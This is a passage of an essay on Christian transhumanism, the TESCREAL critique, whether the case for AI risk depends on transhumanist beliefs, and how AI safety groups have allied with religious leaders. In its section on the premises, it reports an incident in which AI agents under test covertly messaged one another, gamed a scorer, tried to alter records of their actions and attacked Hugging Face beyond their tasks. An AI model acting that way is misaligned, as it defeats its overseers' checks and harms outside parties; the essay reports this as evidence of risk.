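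Some Christian transhumanists close this gap by calling resurrection a technology. Strom, who has served on the association's board, argues in *A Christian Transhumanist Confession* that if the world is a simulation, God is its programmer and can run a dead person's consciousness again somewhere else. Strom infers that resurrection is "an advanced form of technology". Benek reaches a similar conclusion more directly, by calling all matter "divine technology". But if everything is technology, calling resurrection a technology does not show what a laboratory could do. Bjork (2020) objects in *Will Transhumanism Solve Death?* that treating death as a technical problem ignores what the Bible teaches about why people die and about the judgement that follows.

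The Christian Transhumanist Association's own statement is more careful than Strom's. The association says that resurrection is God's work, that God calls people to take part in it, and that nobody could engineer the final resurrection alone. It does not explain what taking part would involve.

### Where they differ on uploading and death

Uploading has little support in the association. *From San Junipero to Eternity?*, an introduction to a set of articles in the journal *Zygon*, cites Redding and Cole-Turner as evidence that the group affirms the renewal of the body and has "no role for a fleshless future". Gunnell thinks nobody has yet given a sound reason to believe that consciousness could continue on a computer. Benek objects to leaving humanity behind, and says the "trans" in transhumanism should mean moving across the whole range of being human. But his claim that all matter is divine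 technology gives him no obvious reason to prefer neurons to silicon. Strom is the most open to successors, and writes that God's future image-bearers "may or may not be biological Homo sapiens".

They disagree more about death. In the AI and Faith interview, Redding quotes G. K. Chesterton's complaint that people are too weak to want undying vigour, and he welcomes transhumanists as allies because they still hope for it. Benek calls death and disease enemies but says death "should not be the primary issue". He thinks secular transhumanists put it first because they do not know Jesus, and that Christians should put forming virtue first. Cole-Turner complains that secular transhumanists concentrate on lengthening life and have too little idea of how a person might be transformed. He looks to the Orthodox teaching on deification for a fuller account, whereas Benek would rather not press that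 teaching on evangelicals who find it strange.

Benek puts virtue first because he thinks "only virtuous people will create virtuous tech". Fritz Haber is a counterexample. He found the chemical process behind the fertiliser that now helps feed billions of people, and he also directed Germany's use of poison gas in the First World War. The character of whoever controls a technology matters more as the technology becomes more powerful, but that is a reason to work on virtue alongside medicine rather than before it.

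### What the association says about AI

The Christian Transhumanist Association's home page opens with the words "AI could remake the world—or end it". In its calmer statement of positions, the association calls AI a powerful tool and a serious moral challenge, recommends being "hopeful but disciplined", and denies any commitment to "blanket accelerationism". It says members may disagree about existential risk and regulation. In 2026 the association's *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a mostly friendly reply to Pope Leo's encyclical, went further and described AI development as increasingly reckless.

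The Christian Transhumanist Association addresses most of its requests to developers. Its *AI and human flourishing* asks that people stay responsible for the systems they deploy, that the benefits reach more than an elite, that developers judge systems by the human good they do, and that everyone take the possible moral status of machines seriously before the question becomes urgent. Its *Super-Intelligence* asks developers to measure and publish the effects of AI, and calls for extremely high ethical standards for anyone allowed to connect their mind to an AI. It also expects human-level AI to take "a decade or more", an estimate that looks out of date now that public models finish some tasks that take skilled people more than a day.

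The association asks much less of governments, and proposes no licence, treaty or pause on either page. This omission is surprising if AI could end the world, because holding a company responsible afterwards would help nobody. A developer could meet every request on both pages and still train a system that nobody could control.

The most unusual request is that developers build Christian "archetypes" into advanced AI, such as the Good Shepherd and the Suffering Servant. Strom prefers this to rules because what matters is "the renewal of the heart". The problem he identifies is real, since a machine might obey a rule only while someone was watching. But the training data of today's language models already includes the Gospels many times over. A model can describe the Good Samaritan perfectly without being disposed to help anyone, and Gunnell leaves it to developers to work out how to instill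 that disposition.

Gunnell also expects a superintelligence to infer a creator from the order of the universe, and probably to conclude that Jesus best represents him. Some in the association think it might become the greatest evangelist ever. But belief in God would not by itself make a superintelligence safe for people, since in the Letter of James even the demons believe in God.

### Does intelligence lead to goodness?

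Redding (2024), in *Playing God*, offers a theological reason for hope by rejecting Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Citing the Orthodox theologian David Bentley Hart, he argues that a rational mind always seeks what it takes to be good, and that the better it understands the good, the more it wants it, so on this view "intelligence itself is alignment".

The devil is an obvious difficulty because he has a superior mind and an evil will. Redding denies that Satan is a superintelligence and compares him to a virus or a parasite. He points to Dante's Satan, who is trapped in ice that his own beating wings keep frozen.

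This protects the theory without making the people it is meant to reassure any safer. Safety researchers use "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. If Redding reserves the word for minds that love the good, then a machine that planned better than everyone but loved nothing would not count as intelligent. It could still kill people, as viruses have killed millions without understanding anything.

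Redding proposes that people bring AI up in relationships of reason and trust instead of hard-coding its values. He bases this on Richard Dawkins's observation that what helps a gene spread depends on how it reaches the next generation. Nearly all of an animal's own genes leave through its eggs or sperm, so they do best if the animal thrives, but a parasite's genes can leave by another route and may do best if the animal sneezes, weakens or dies. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Redding applies this to ideas, some of which spread by appealing to reason and others by disabling it.

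The analogy is good, but it also gives a reason for worry. AI systems depend on people to build their chips and power stations, so for now their future depends partly on ours. A system that could copy itself and run its own factories would no longer depend on our thriving. By Dawkins's reasoning, it may then change from a partner into a parasite, however well people had treated it.

In the interview, Redding also accuses Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk of planning from fear. He says that many people under their influence want to perfect "tools of torture and psychological enslavement" to control AI, and that the AI might learn to use these tools on us. This caricatures Yudkowsky, who wanted to build an AI with good goals and later called for a halt because nobody knew how. Redding instead proposes that we treat others as we would like a superintelligence to treat us, since nearly everything people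 do may become training data. That is sensible advice, but an AI that has learned how kind people behave may not have kindness as a goal.

Other Christian transhumanists are far less cautious than the association. The blog post *A Rapid Acent to Superintelligence is Humanity’s Safest Harbor* (2026) compares the arrival of superintelligence to walking across hot coals and argues that people should get through it as fast as possible. This argument assumes that they will be safe afterward.

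### God's work or a human project?

Wesley J. Smith, a conservative American writer, argues that a person can no more be a Christian transhumanist than a Christian Muslim. He says transhumanists think people can achieve immortality, whereas Christians receive eternal life from a merciful God. Peters (2024), in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, partly agrees. He prefers the name "Transhumanist Christianity" because the noun should name the main commitment. Christians could then adopt only the transhumanist ideas that serve their mission.

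Cole-Turner answers the critics more directly. He thinks they separate nature from grace too sharply, because God's transforming presence always reaches people through created things. Christians who baptise with water and thank God for their surgeons already believe something like this. But even if he is right, it does not follow that everything creatures do is God's work. Cole-Turner would judge human attempts at transformation by whether they do people good, which is a reasonable test, but one that a secular ethics committee would also use.

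Smith's objection is strongest against Fedorov. If raising the dead is a task for human beings, then the only hope for the girl who died in 1349 is that scientists succeed. The association avoids this problem by leaving the final resurrection to God. Its members can fight death as doctors do, without believing that everything is lost if they fail.

### Ordinary medicine under a new name?

The more cautious the association is, the harder it is to say what it adds. A missionary doctor in 1900 could have signed all five clauses of the affirmation. Benek himself complains that the movement has not explained how it differs from secular transhumanism. When the reply to Pope Leo spoke of "truly becoming more than human", a reader asked whether "more fully human" would be better, because the original phrase seemed to imply that God's creation of humans had not been enough. Adopting the reader's wording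 would remove one line of criticism, but the pope could then accept much of the association's remaining position.

However, its positions on particular issues go beyond ordinary medicine. It supports longevity research in general, counts even "radically long life" as a blessing, and lists human enhancement among its aims. The philosopher Benedikt Göcke defends a similar middle position, which Peters largely endorses. Göcke sees no theological reason against strengthening existing human abilities, as long as people remain free moral agents and nobody tries to replace humanity with something else. A Christian who holds this view disagrees with the Vatican about whether a healthy person may take a drug to become cleverer, though the affirmation does not mention this disagreement.

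In *The Urgent Need for Christian Transhumanism*, Redding uses the name "Christian transhumanism" to bring Christians and transhumanists together. He admits that some transhumanists talk as if they wanted to get rid of humanity, but he hopes Christians can teach them to value human life and history, and that transhumanists can keep Christians from turning against science. Benek warns that evangelicals may resist, because the quickest way to alarm them is to put the words "trans" and "humanism" together without explanation.

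## Does the case for AI risk depend on transhumanist beliefs?

Someone who rejects every hope that Cannon, Redding and Bostrom hold still has to decide whether to believe the warnings about AI. Transhumanists developed many of those warnings, so it is natural to suspect that a person has to share their hopes to share their fears. One way to check is to write out the argument:

1. Developers may build AI systems that are more capable than people, including at the kinds of planning and persuasion that give people power.
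2. Such systems may pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. Present methods cannot reliably prevent this.
4. If a system like that pursued the wrong goals, the result could be disastrous.
5. So anyone who builds such a system with present methods risks a disaster.

These premises might rest on unstated beliefs that machines can be conscious, that a person is a pattern which could survive in a computer (patternism), and that a posthuman future is desirable.

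### The premises one by one

The first premise is about what a system can do. A chess engine beats every grandmaster, though hardly anyone thinks it has feelings. The premise doesn't depend on patternism either, because it doesn't involve scanning anyone. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan says that Silicon Valley's arguments about AI tend to assume "that human minds aren't special or unique". But the premise doesn't require that assumption. A person can believe that God gives every human being an immortal soul and also that a machine could plan better than people do.

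One religious view does conflict with the premise. Aquinas taught that the intellect does not work through any bodily organ, and a follower might infer that no machine could grasp an abstract idea or match people at science. The inference about science is doubtful, because public AI models already finish some software tasks that take skilled people more than a day. Either that work does not require an immaterial intellect, or machines can do it another way.

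For the second premise, a "goal" need only be whatever a system steers towards, as in Yudkowsky's account of optimisation. The best recent evidence is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes OpenAI's July 2026 test of the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some tasks were impossible by accident.

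Agents with impossible tasks found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they looked for ways to fool it and to alter the records of their actions. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers, and that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

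An agent that discovered the board wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". It makes no difference to Hugging Face whether the agent actually felt excited. The attack happened, even if a philosopher who denies that machines have motives or expectations would describe it in other words.

METR's investigation was limited because its team had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable", and some of the activity was missing from its data. The agents under investigation were also pursuing something close to what their developers had rewarded, a passing score. So the incident is good evidence that systems can pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted, but it does not show what a system more capable than people would do. One of the investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot and offers a personal forecast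 that it "might be the last one we get".

The third premise is about engineering, and better methods could one day make it false. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to solve the problem.

Two harsh critics of transhumanism also support this premise. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, they want developers to build systems with a defined purpose instead. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows roughly what will cross it. Torres goes further, telling the Religion News Service in *Is a secular religion propelling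 the AI race?* that even the best outcome of the present race is one in which our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Torres, a former transhumanist, now rejects the whole programme but still expects it to end in extinction.

The fourth premise requires only that it would be terrible if very many people died or lost control of their future. The system could cause this without hating anyone, just as farmers who drain a marsh can kill the frogs without having anything against them. Some Christians may doubt that AI could cause human extinction, because they believe Christ will return to a living humanity. They can still accept the premise, because an outcome can be "disastrous" without causing extinction. The Black Death, for example, killed at least a third of Europe's people.

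None of the four premises depends on any of the three beliefs. The premises may still be false, and people who accept all four can disagree about how likely the disaster is, even if they are all transhumanists or all Southern Baptists. Someone who gives the first premise an 80% chance, and each of the other three a 50% chance if the ones before it hold, gets a 10% chance of disaster (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Someone who gives each premise 10% on the same basis gets one chance in 10,000.

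### Where transhumanist beliefs enter

Transhumanist beliefs matter more when people ask how much would be lost and what should happen after the danger has passed. Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, a permanent ban on superintelligence could itself be a catastrophe, because humanity might never become posthuman. Someone who accepts only the four premises could consider the same ban a complete success.

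Counting digital people also changes the argument. Gleiberman's 2023 University of Antwerp working paper, *Effective Altruism*, quotes Bostrom's calculation in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" that colonising our part of the universe one second sooner would bring about more than 10²⁹ additional human lives, most of them simulated. Bostrom's later estimate, which Globaia includes in its digest of Gebru and Torres's paper, allows for 10⁵⁸ digital people in all. The table shows how such a number affects the value of making extinction slightly less likely.

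| Cut in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting the 8.2 billion people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting 10⁵⁸ digital people |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 82 million | 10⁵⁶ |
| One in a million | 8,200 | 10⁵² |
| One in 10²⁰ | Less than a ten-billionth of one life | 10³⁸ |

In the first two rows, the people alive now are reason enough to act. The case depends on the digital people only in the last row, and few AI safety researchers think the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near that small. Brennan similarly argues that people who worry about AI generally expect it within decades, and that nobody reorganises their life around a one-in-a-billion chance because of the digital minds it might affect.

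The last column does depend on machine consciousness, since simulated people who felt nothing would not be worth creating, but not on patternism, since most of these people would be new and would not have to be the same person as anyone who was scanned.

Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, because a delay of a million years would matter little compared with losing the whole future. He estimated that cutting the risk of that loss by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who counts only people alive now would accept a far shorter delay. Belief in a vast digital future can therefore make a person willing to wait much longer for superintelligence, though much less willing to give it up.

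### Extrapolating what humanity wants

Yudkowsky's best-known proposal for what a superintelligence should aim at, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004, also reflects his transhumanism. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. His simplest example is a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If you ask for box A because you wrongly think the diamond is in it, in a sense you want box B.

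The method does not guarantee a transhumanist result. If people would prefer, on reflection, to grow old and die, the AI would have to respect that. But the method assumes that a faster and better-informed version of a person is a better judge of what that person should have. Someone who hopes to become such a version will find this natural, but a Christian who thinks people go wrong mainly because of a flawed will is less likely to accept it, since thinking faster might only help a proud man find better excuses for his pride.

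Yudkowsky partly allows for this by including the people we wish to be, so a proud man would count as humble if he wanted to be, but not if he was happy with himself. Many believers would add that what is good does not depend on what anyone would wish, however well informed. But they could also take some comfort from the proposal, because if God exists, people who knew enough would presumably know that, and their wishes would change accordingly.

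A person can believe that AI is dangerous without holding transhumanist beliefs. Yudkowsky later advised against giving the first superintelligence the goal he had proposed, coherent extrapolated volition (roughly, doing what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly), because it is too complicated.

### A halt or a pause?

In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, Torres argues that Yudkowsky's call to stop AI is less radical than it sounds. Torres says that Yudkowsky wants a temporary pause and would build superintelligence as soon as possible once researchers knew how to give it human values, and that it would then turn people into digital posthumans. Brennan describes the same proposal as an indefinite pause. The two descriptions are compatible, since a pause with no set end date can still be meant to last only until researchers know how to give AI human values.

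The four premises support a halt only while the third is true. If researchers found a reliable method of alignment, Yudkowsky would lose his main reason for stopping, but a theologian who objects to replacing human beings would still have the same reason to object. Until researchers find such a method, Yudkowsky and the theologian can support the same law.

Torres also calls Yudkowsky a "pro-extinctionist", someone willing to see humanity replaced by posthumans. Brennan answered in the RNS article that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". This disagreement is partly about personal identity. If everyone uploaded, a patternist could say nobody had died, while Hershenov would say the human race was extinct. Brennan grants that Torres may believe an upload with Brennan's memories would be "not Ozy", and objects mainly to the contempt. Torres's charge therefore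 depends on a view of personal identity that many religious critics of uploading share.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In their main paper, published in *First Monday* in 2024, Gebru and Torres argue that seven overlapping ideologies drive companies' race to build AGI: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, abbreviated as TESCREAL. Cosmists expect humans to merge with technology and spread through the universe. Longtermists think that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Jaiswal says that Gebru and Torres trace the whole bundle to early twentieth-century eugenics and find the same discriminatory attitudes in both, including a preoccupation with IQ. Torres's encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, adds nineteenth-century Russian cosmism to the bundle's roots. Fedorov, the first Russian cosmist, was a devout Christian.

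The evidence of personal ties between AI companies and transhumanism or related movements is strong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had worked for Ben Goertzel, the founder of modern cosmism, who popularised the term "AGI". DeepMind got early money from Peter Thiel with the help of the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel had founded. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and said he was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. RNS reports that many of Anthropic's founders and some of its first investors had ties to effective altruism.

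The evidence about money is harder to interpret. Gebru and Torres name eight current or former billionaires, including Musk, Thiel, Altman and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who they say have together contributed tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. But the list also includes Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who thinks that slowing AI down leads to deaths, while Tallinn has paid for research on how AI might kill everyone. Their combined spending does not show that they were funding the same goals.

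The thesis is about why people are building AGI, so even if it is entirely correct, it doesn't refute the premises, which are about what will happen if those people succeed. If anything, it makes the first premise more likely, since it describes very rich and determined people who have wanted superintelligence for decades.

### Lazar, Brennan and Torres's answers

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told RNS that the thesis "is highly polemical, and ignores many other strands in the history of AI". He also said that Gebru and Torres attack anyone who disagrees with them on social media. Torres answered that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging, and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement that is dangerous, "often racist", and powerful.

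In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, Torres challenges Lazar to explain how the race for superintelligence started without mentioning all seven ideologies, and says it is impossible. That may be true, but Lazar's complaint was about what else the explanation must include, such as the academics who kept working on neural networks when few people would fund them, or the video games that created a market for fast graphics chips. The ideologies could be a necessary part of the explanation without being sufficient, just as the assassination in Sarajevo is necessary but not sufficient to explain the First World War.

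Brennan accepts that the acronym refers to something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything to do with AI but share background assumptions that an outsider would notice. However, Brennan objects that Torres writes as though anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan thinks the real dispute is over facts, because whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years.

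Torres replies that members of the bundle exaggerate small differences, and compares ideologies to positions on a six-foot-wide wall map. Up close, the seven ideologies in the bundle have separate positions, but from across the room they merge into one spot, with Gebru and Torres more than five feet away. On this map, Yudkowsky is almost on top of Guillaume Verdon, the best-known "accelerationist", who wants superintelligence as soon as possible and would not mind if it replaced us.

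This description is fairly accurate about what Yudkowsky and Verdon hope for in the distant future, but not about what they want governments to do now. On whether companies should be allowed to build superintelligence in the next few years, Yudkowsky's position is close to that of Torres, who by Brennan's account supports a moratorium that might be permanent, while Verdon's is at the opposite extreme.

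In the same essay, Torres concedes that a person must believe we ought to create a posthuman species to count as a TESCREAList, though Gebru may read the term differently. On Torres's reading, a Baptist who accepts the four premises but wants humanity to stay human is not a TESCREAList, and the criticisms of the bundle do not apply to her.

### Why origins do not settle the argument

Some critics go further than Gebru and Torres's question about motives. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper about the quarrel between AI ethics and alignment researchers, reports that some on the ethics side think these ideologies undermine "the moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment research.

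Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, developed correlation and regression while studying heredity. People who audit algorithms for racial bias now routinely use both. Galton's motives are a good reason to distrust his opinions about race, but they do not make his statistical methods invalid. Similarly, a reader can check the second premise against the records of the Hugging Face attack without knowing anything about the Extropians.

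Gleiberman accuses effective altruism of being a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism and says its leaders adopted the language of safety to make transhumanism respectable. She cites a 2002 strategy document in which James Hughes advised transhumanists to show they cared about safe and fairly distributed technology. She also points out that Bostrom wanted to avoid catastrophe in order to protect the colonisation of space.

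She is right about Bostrom's argument in that paper, and Hughes's advice shows that some transhumanists saw safety as good publicity. But a risk can be real whatever the motives of the people who study it. If a company that hopes to build a beach hotel commissions a flood survey, and the surveyors find that the beach floods every ten years, people who hate the hotel have no reason to doubt them. The Trojan horse theory also fits Yudkowsky badly, because he has asked governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, which someone trying to win public support for it would hardly do.

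### When origins do matter

The origins of a claim matter more when we have to take someone's word for it. Nobody can observe the probability of an AI catastrophe, so estimates depend heavily on judgement, and it is reasonable to ask who is judging. If a thousand people joined a community because the same essays convinced them, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had each reached the conclusion separately. But Yudkowsky's first warnings went against his hopes, which makes them more credible, as when a tobacco company's own scientist says that cigarettes cause cancer. His warnings have less of this advantage now that warning about AI is his career.

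A field's history can also show which questions its founders did not ask. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, uses the TESCREAL thesis to ask whom the field intends to save. It draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the West treats one kind of human being as if it were all of humanity. The paper concludes that visions of liberating everyone leave out Black people and other marginalised groups. *Views on AI aren't binary* reports a similar charge, that elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them until it has hurt everybody else.

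These criticisms don't refute any of the premises, since an AI that killed everyone would also kill the poor. But they do reveal a gap in defining safety as control, because a system that never escaped its developers' control could still wrongly refuse a Black family a mortgage. Researchers who started by asking how humanity might travel to other stars were unlikely to think of that kind of harm first.

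Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intellectually able people will have more children until the species loses its intellectual ability. He thought evolution was too slow for this to matter before technology overtook it. But under his definition of existential risk, the entry belongs on the list only if a less intelligent humanity would have lost much of its potential. A theologian such as Reinders, who bases human worth on God's friendship, would want to debate that assumption before making such a list.

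### Who chooses the values?

In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV discusses alignment and demands open debate about the values that AI is given. Alignment researchers often say that they want AI to do what people intend, without specifying which people. If a dozen engineers decide that privately, the public may not learn what they assumed until the system is in use. Leo's demand would bring those assumptions into the open, and it applies to Catholic engineers as much as to transhumanist ones.

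His approach differs from Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which a machine predicts what people would conclude if they were wiser. In an open debate, people argue for themselves, however ignorant they are, and can see who won and object. But eight billion people will not agree about abortion or the afterlife, and a majority could impose its values on everyone else. Believers who take part need only think that nobody should settle the matter in secret, not that the result decides what is right.

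Debate also cannot replace the technical work. Even if all citizens agreed that an AI should never help a government torture prisoners, engineers would still need a reliable way to make it refuse.

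## Has the AI safety movement separated itself from transhumanism in practice?

Transhumanists can make arguments that don't depend on transhumanism. Whether the AI safety movement has separated itself in practice depends on who leads and funds its organisations, what projects they support, and what future they say they want, all of which vary a great deal.

| Group | Leaders and money | Position on enhancement | Future they say they want |
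|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Transhumanist founder; money now mostly from effective altruists and cryptocurrency | Promotes raising human intelligence | Superintelligence eventually, after a long halt |
| Future of Life Institute | Mixed leadership; some of the same donors as MIRI | Criticises people who want to alter humanity | AI tools that people can control |
| PauseAI | Volunteers and a small non-profit | None | A pause, with no agreed view of what follows |
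| Safety teams in AI companies | Employers who want very capable AI | Varies; OpenAI invests in brain interfaces | Powerful AI that is safe to use |

### Donors, projects and hopes

MIRI's donors have changed more than its aims. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists among its past donors Peter Thiel's foundation, which gave $1.6 million, and Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur who promotes digital immortality. The largest recent donor is Open Philanthropy, which has given $15.9 million and was started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz himself gave $10 million in early 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). He is known for supporting effective altruism, not transhumanism. But the next largest recent donor, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, funds research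 on ageing as well.

Donors are a poor guide to an organisation's aims. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have both been large donors to MIRI and were both early investors in Anthropic, which MIRI is campaigning to close. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Anthropic can't exist" in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead MIRI, invite biotechnologists, funders and policymakers to contact them about making people smarter. They would enhance people slowly, start with people who are visibly altruistic, and have them work in a well-designed institution. MIRI has also said since 2024 that it wants humanity to build superintelligence once people know how to do so safely. Its staff may not share all of their founder's hopes, but MIRI has not separated itself from transhumanism in its projects or its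 stated goals for the future.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, has similar backers. Tallinn was one of its founders, and Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. Its public position is very different. FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) complains in its preamble that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity. The copy on FLI's site ends with a link to Altman's essay "The Merge", so the complaint probably covers joining people to machines.

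However, the preamble commits FLI more than it commits the signatories, because only FLI put its name to it. The signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles that follow, and none of those principles forbids embryo selection, brain implants or life extension. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, could therefore sign without giving up any of MIRI's plans. London Futurists also signed, although its chair, David Wood, wrote a book called *The Abolition of Aging*. Michael Baggot, a Catholic priest and bioethicist, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed too.

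The signatories agreed to a principle that AI systems must not receive legal personhood and that nobody should design them to deserve it. If an uploaded mind counts as an AI system, this principle means that nobody should make one, which conflicts with the hope of living on as software.

PauseAI is a network of volunteers and local groups who ask governments to pause the development of superhuman AI. Its members don't have to agree about what should happen after a pause, so a Baptist and a believer in cryonics can campaign together. PauseAI has separated itself from transhumanism more completely than MIRI or FLI, mainly because its programme is much narrower.

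Safety teams inside AI companies are harder to classify because they don't set their employers' goals. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI might help double the human lifespan. A researcher can test whether a model obeys a shutdown command without sharing either ambition, but the better those tests work, the more easily the company can keep building AI.

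Some people in the movement see no reason to separate from transhumanism. *Transhumanism and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that technophiles developed AI safety because they wanted highly intelligent AI without the immense risks. Nobody calls a civil engineer "anti-bridge" for making sure that bridges stay up. The post's description fits Yudkowsky in 2003, but not a PauseAI volunteer who would be happy if nobody ever built highly intelligent AI.

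### Geoffrey Miller's talk to national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, has belonged to the effective altruist and rationalist communities for years. In September 2025 he warned about AI at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, to an audience that mostly distrusts both communities. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, many of whom were religious and some of whom worked for the Trump administration. Miller later posted the text of his talk on LessWrong, the rationalists' main discussion site, as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025).

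He argued that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He covered extinction briefly, because he finds that many listeners think it is too remote, and spent most of the talk on what would happen if people survived. In that case, he said, AI tutors would teach children the AI developers' values. Nobody would have a job, so every family would live on welfare that AI companies might one day stop paying for. Artificial partners would make human ones seem disappointing. Developers who had lost traditional religion would treat superintelligence as a god.

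Miller wanted a worldwide halt, with treaties and a campaign of moral stigma. He urged his audience to treat the developers as traitors to their species and nation and "apostates to our faith". To people who feared that China would go ahead anyway, he answered that the two countries were racing off a cliff. A superintelligence would take power from whoever built it, so neither country would gain by cheating on a ban. This argument would deter cheating only if both governments believed it, because a government that thought it could control a superintelligence would still be tempted to cheat.

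Miller mentioned transhumanism only to criticise it. He listed "transhumanist values" among the things AI tutors would teach, and rationalists among the groups who shared in a "millenarian cult". Kaj Sotala wrote on LessWrong that he had expected to approve strongly of a talk that looked for common ground with conservatives, but the talk demonised much of the AI safety community. He thought listeners would discount the people who had done most to understand the problem. Miller replied that stigma is the main social power campaigners have, and that technical safety work often does little more than make companies look responsible.

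Another reader pointed out that many rationalists, including Yudkowsky, also want to stop superintelligence. Miller answered that he had described an overlap between communities, not total agreement. But his audience had no way of knowing that, and a senator's aide who remembered the talk might well refuse to meet someone from MIRI.

Other readers doubted whether the alliance would last. One thought many of the conservatives' complaints were about AI's political bias, and that a company could satisfy them with a chatbot biased in their favor. He would have trusted the Catholic Church more, because he expected it to keep to its principles. Another recalled that the United States had allied with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and thought people who offer to help save the world should be welcomed.

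On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether Miller really opposed transhumanism and atheism. If he did not, the reader wrote, it seemed disrespectful and manipulative to talk as if he shared his listeners' fears. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and now called himself an agnostic, because he saw a slight chance that the world is a simulation whose programmers would be much like gods. He said he did not oppose polygenic screening of embryos or making people a little healthier or smarter in each generation. He objected to replacing humanity with machines, and thought too many transhumanists had come to despise human beings as they are.

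Someone who accepts embryo screening can honestly ask people who reject it for help against superintelligence. A Catholic who opposes IVF can campaign against a new casino with a neighbour who had a child through IVF, and neither has to bring it up. Miller's arguments about extinction and jobs have nothing to do with whether parents may choose an embryo.

But a speaker shouldn't encourage listeners to think he agrees with them when he doesn't. Miller came close to doing this when he used "transhumanist" as a term of abuse and included "reproductive tech" in his picture of a ruined future, since many of his listeners would apply both terms to embryo screening. "Our faith" is harder to defend because he did not share that faith, and saying "your faith" instead would have weakened his speech very little.

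Borrowed religious language can also put believers off. *A website you can share with Christians to get them on board*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, led to a discussion of the idea that AI might be the Antichrist. A reader who grew up evangelical and is now Catholic found the argument a stretch, and wrote that they would have taken AI risk less seriously if they had first heard about it this way.

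### Letters, statements and a papal launch

Religious leaders had begun working with AI safety groups before Miller spoke. On 21 May 2025, two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent an open letter to President Trump. They wanted AI tools that help cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that FLI's representatives shared the letter with journalists. In *AI and Public Theology* (Patheos, 2025), the theologian Ted Peters explains why he added his name.

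The ministers agreed with the safety groups about uncontrollable machines but not about how fast AI should advance. They told Trump that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly and that America must win the AI race, though not at any cost, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to race.

On 22 October 2025 (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 2025), FLI launched a statement that came closer to their view. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI names Moore, Kim and Paolo Benanti, who has advised the papacy on AI, alongside leading AI scientists and several Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety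 Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Moore's supporting comment repeated a sentence from the May letter almost word for word, so he did not have to change his position to sign.

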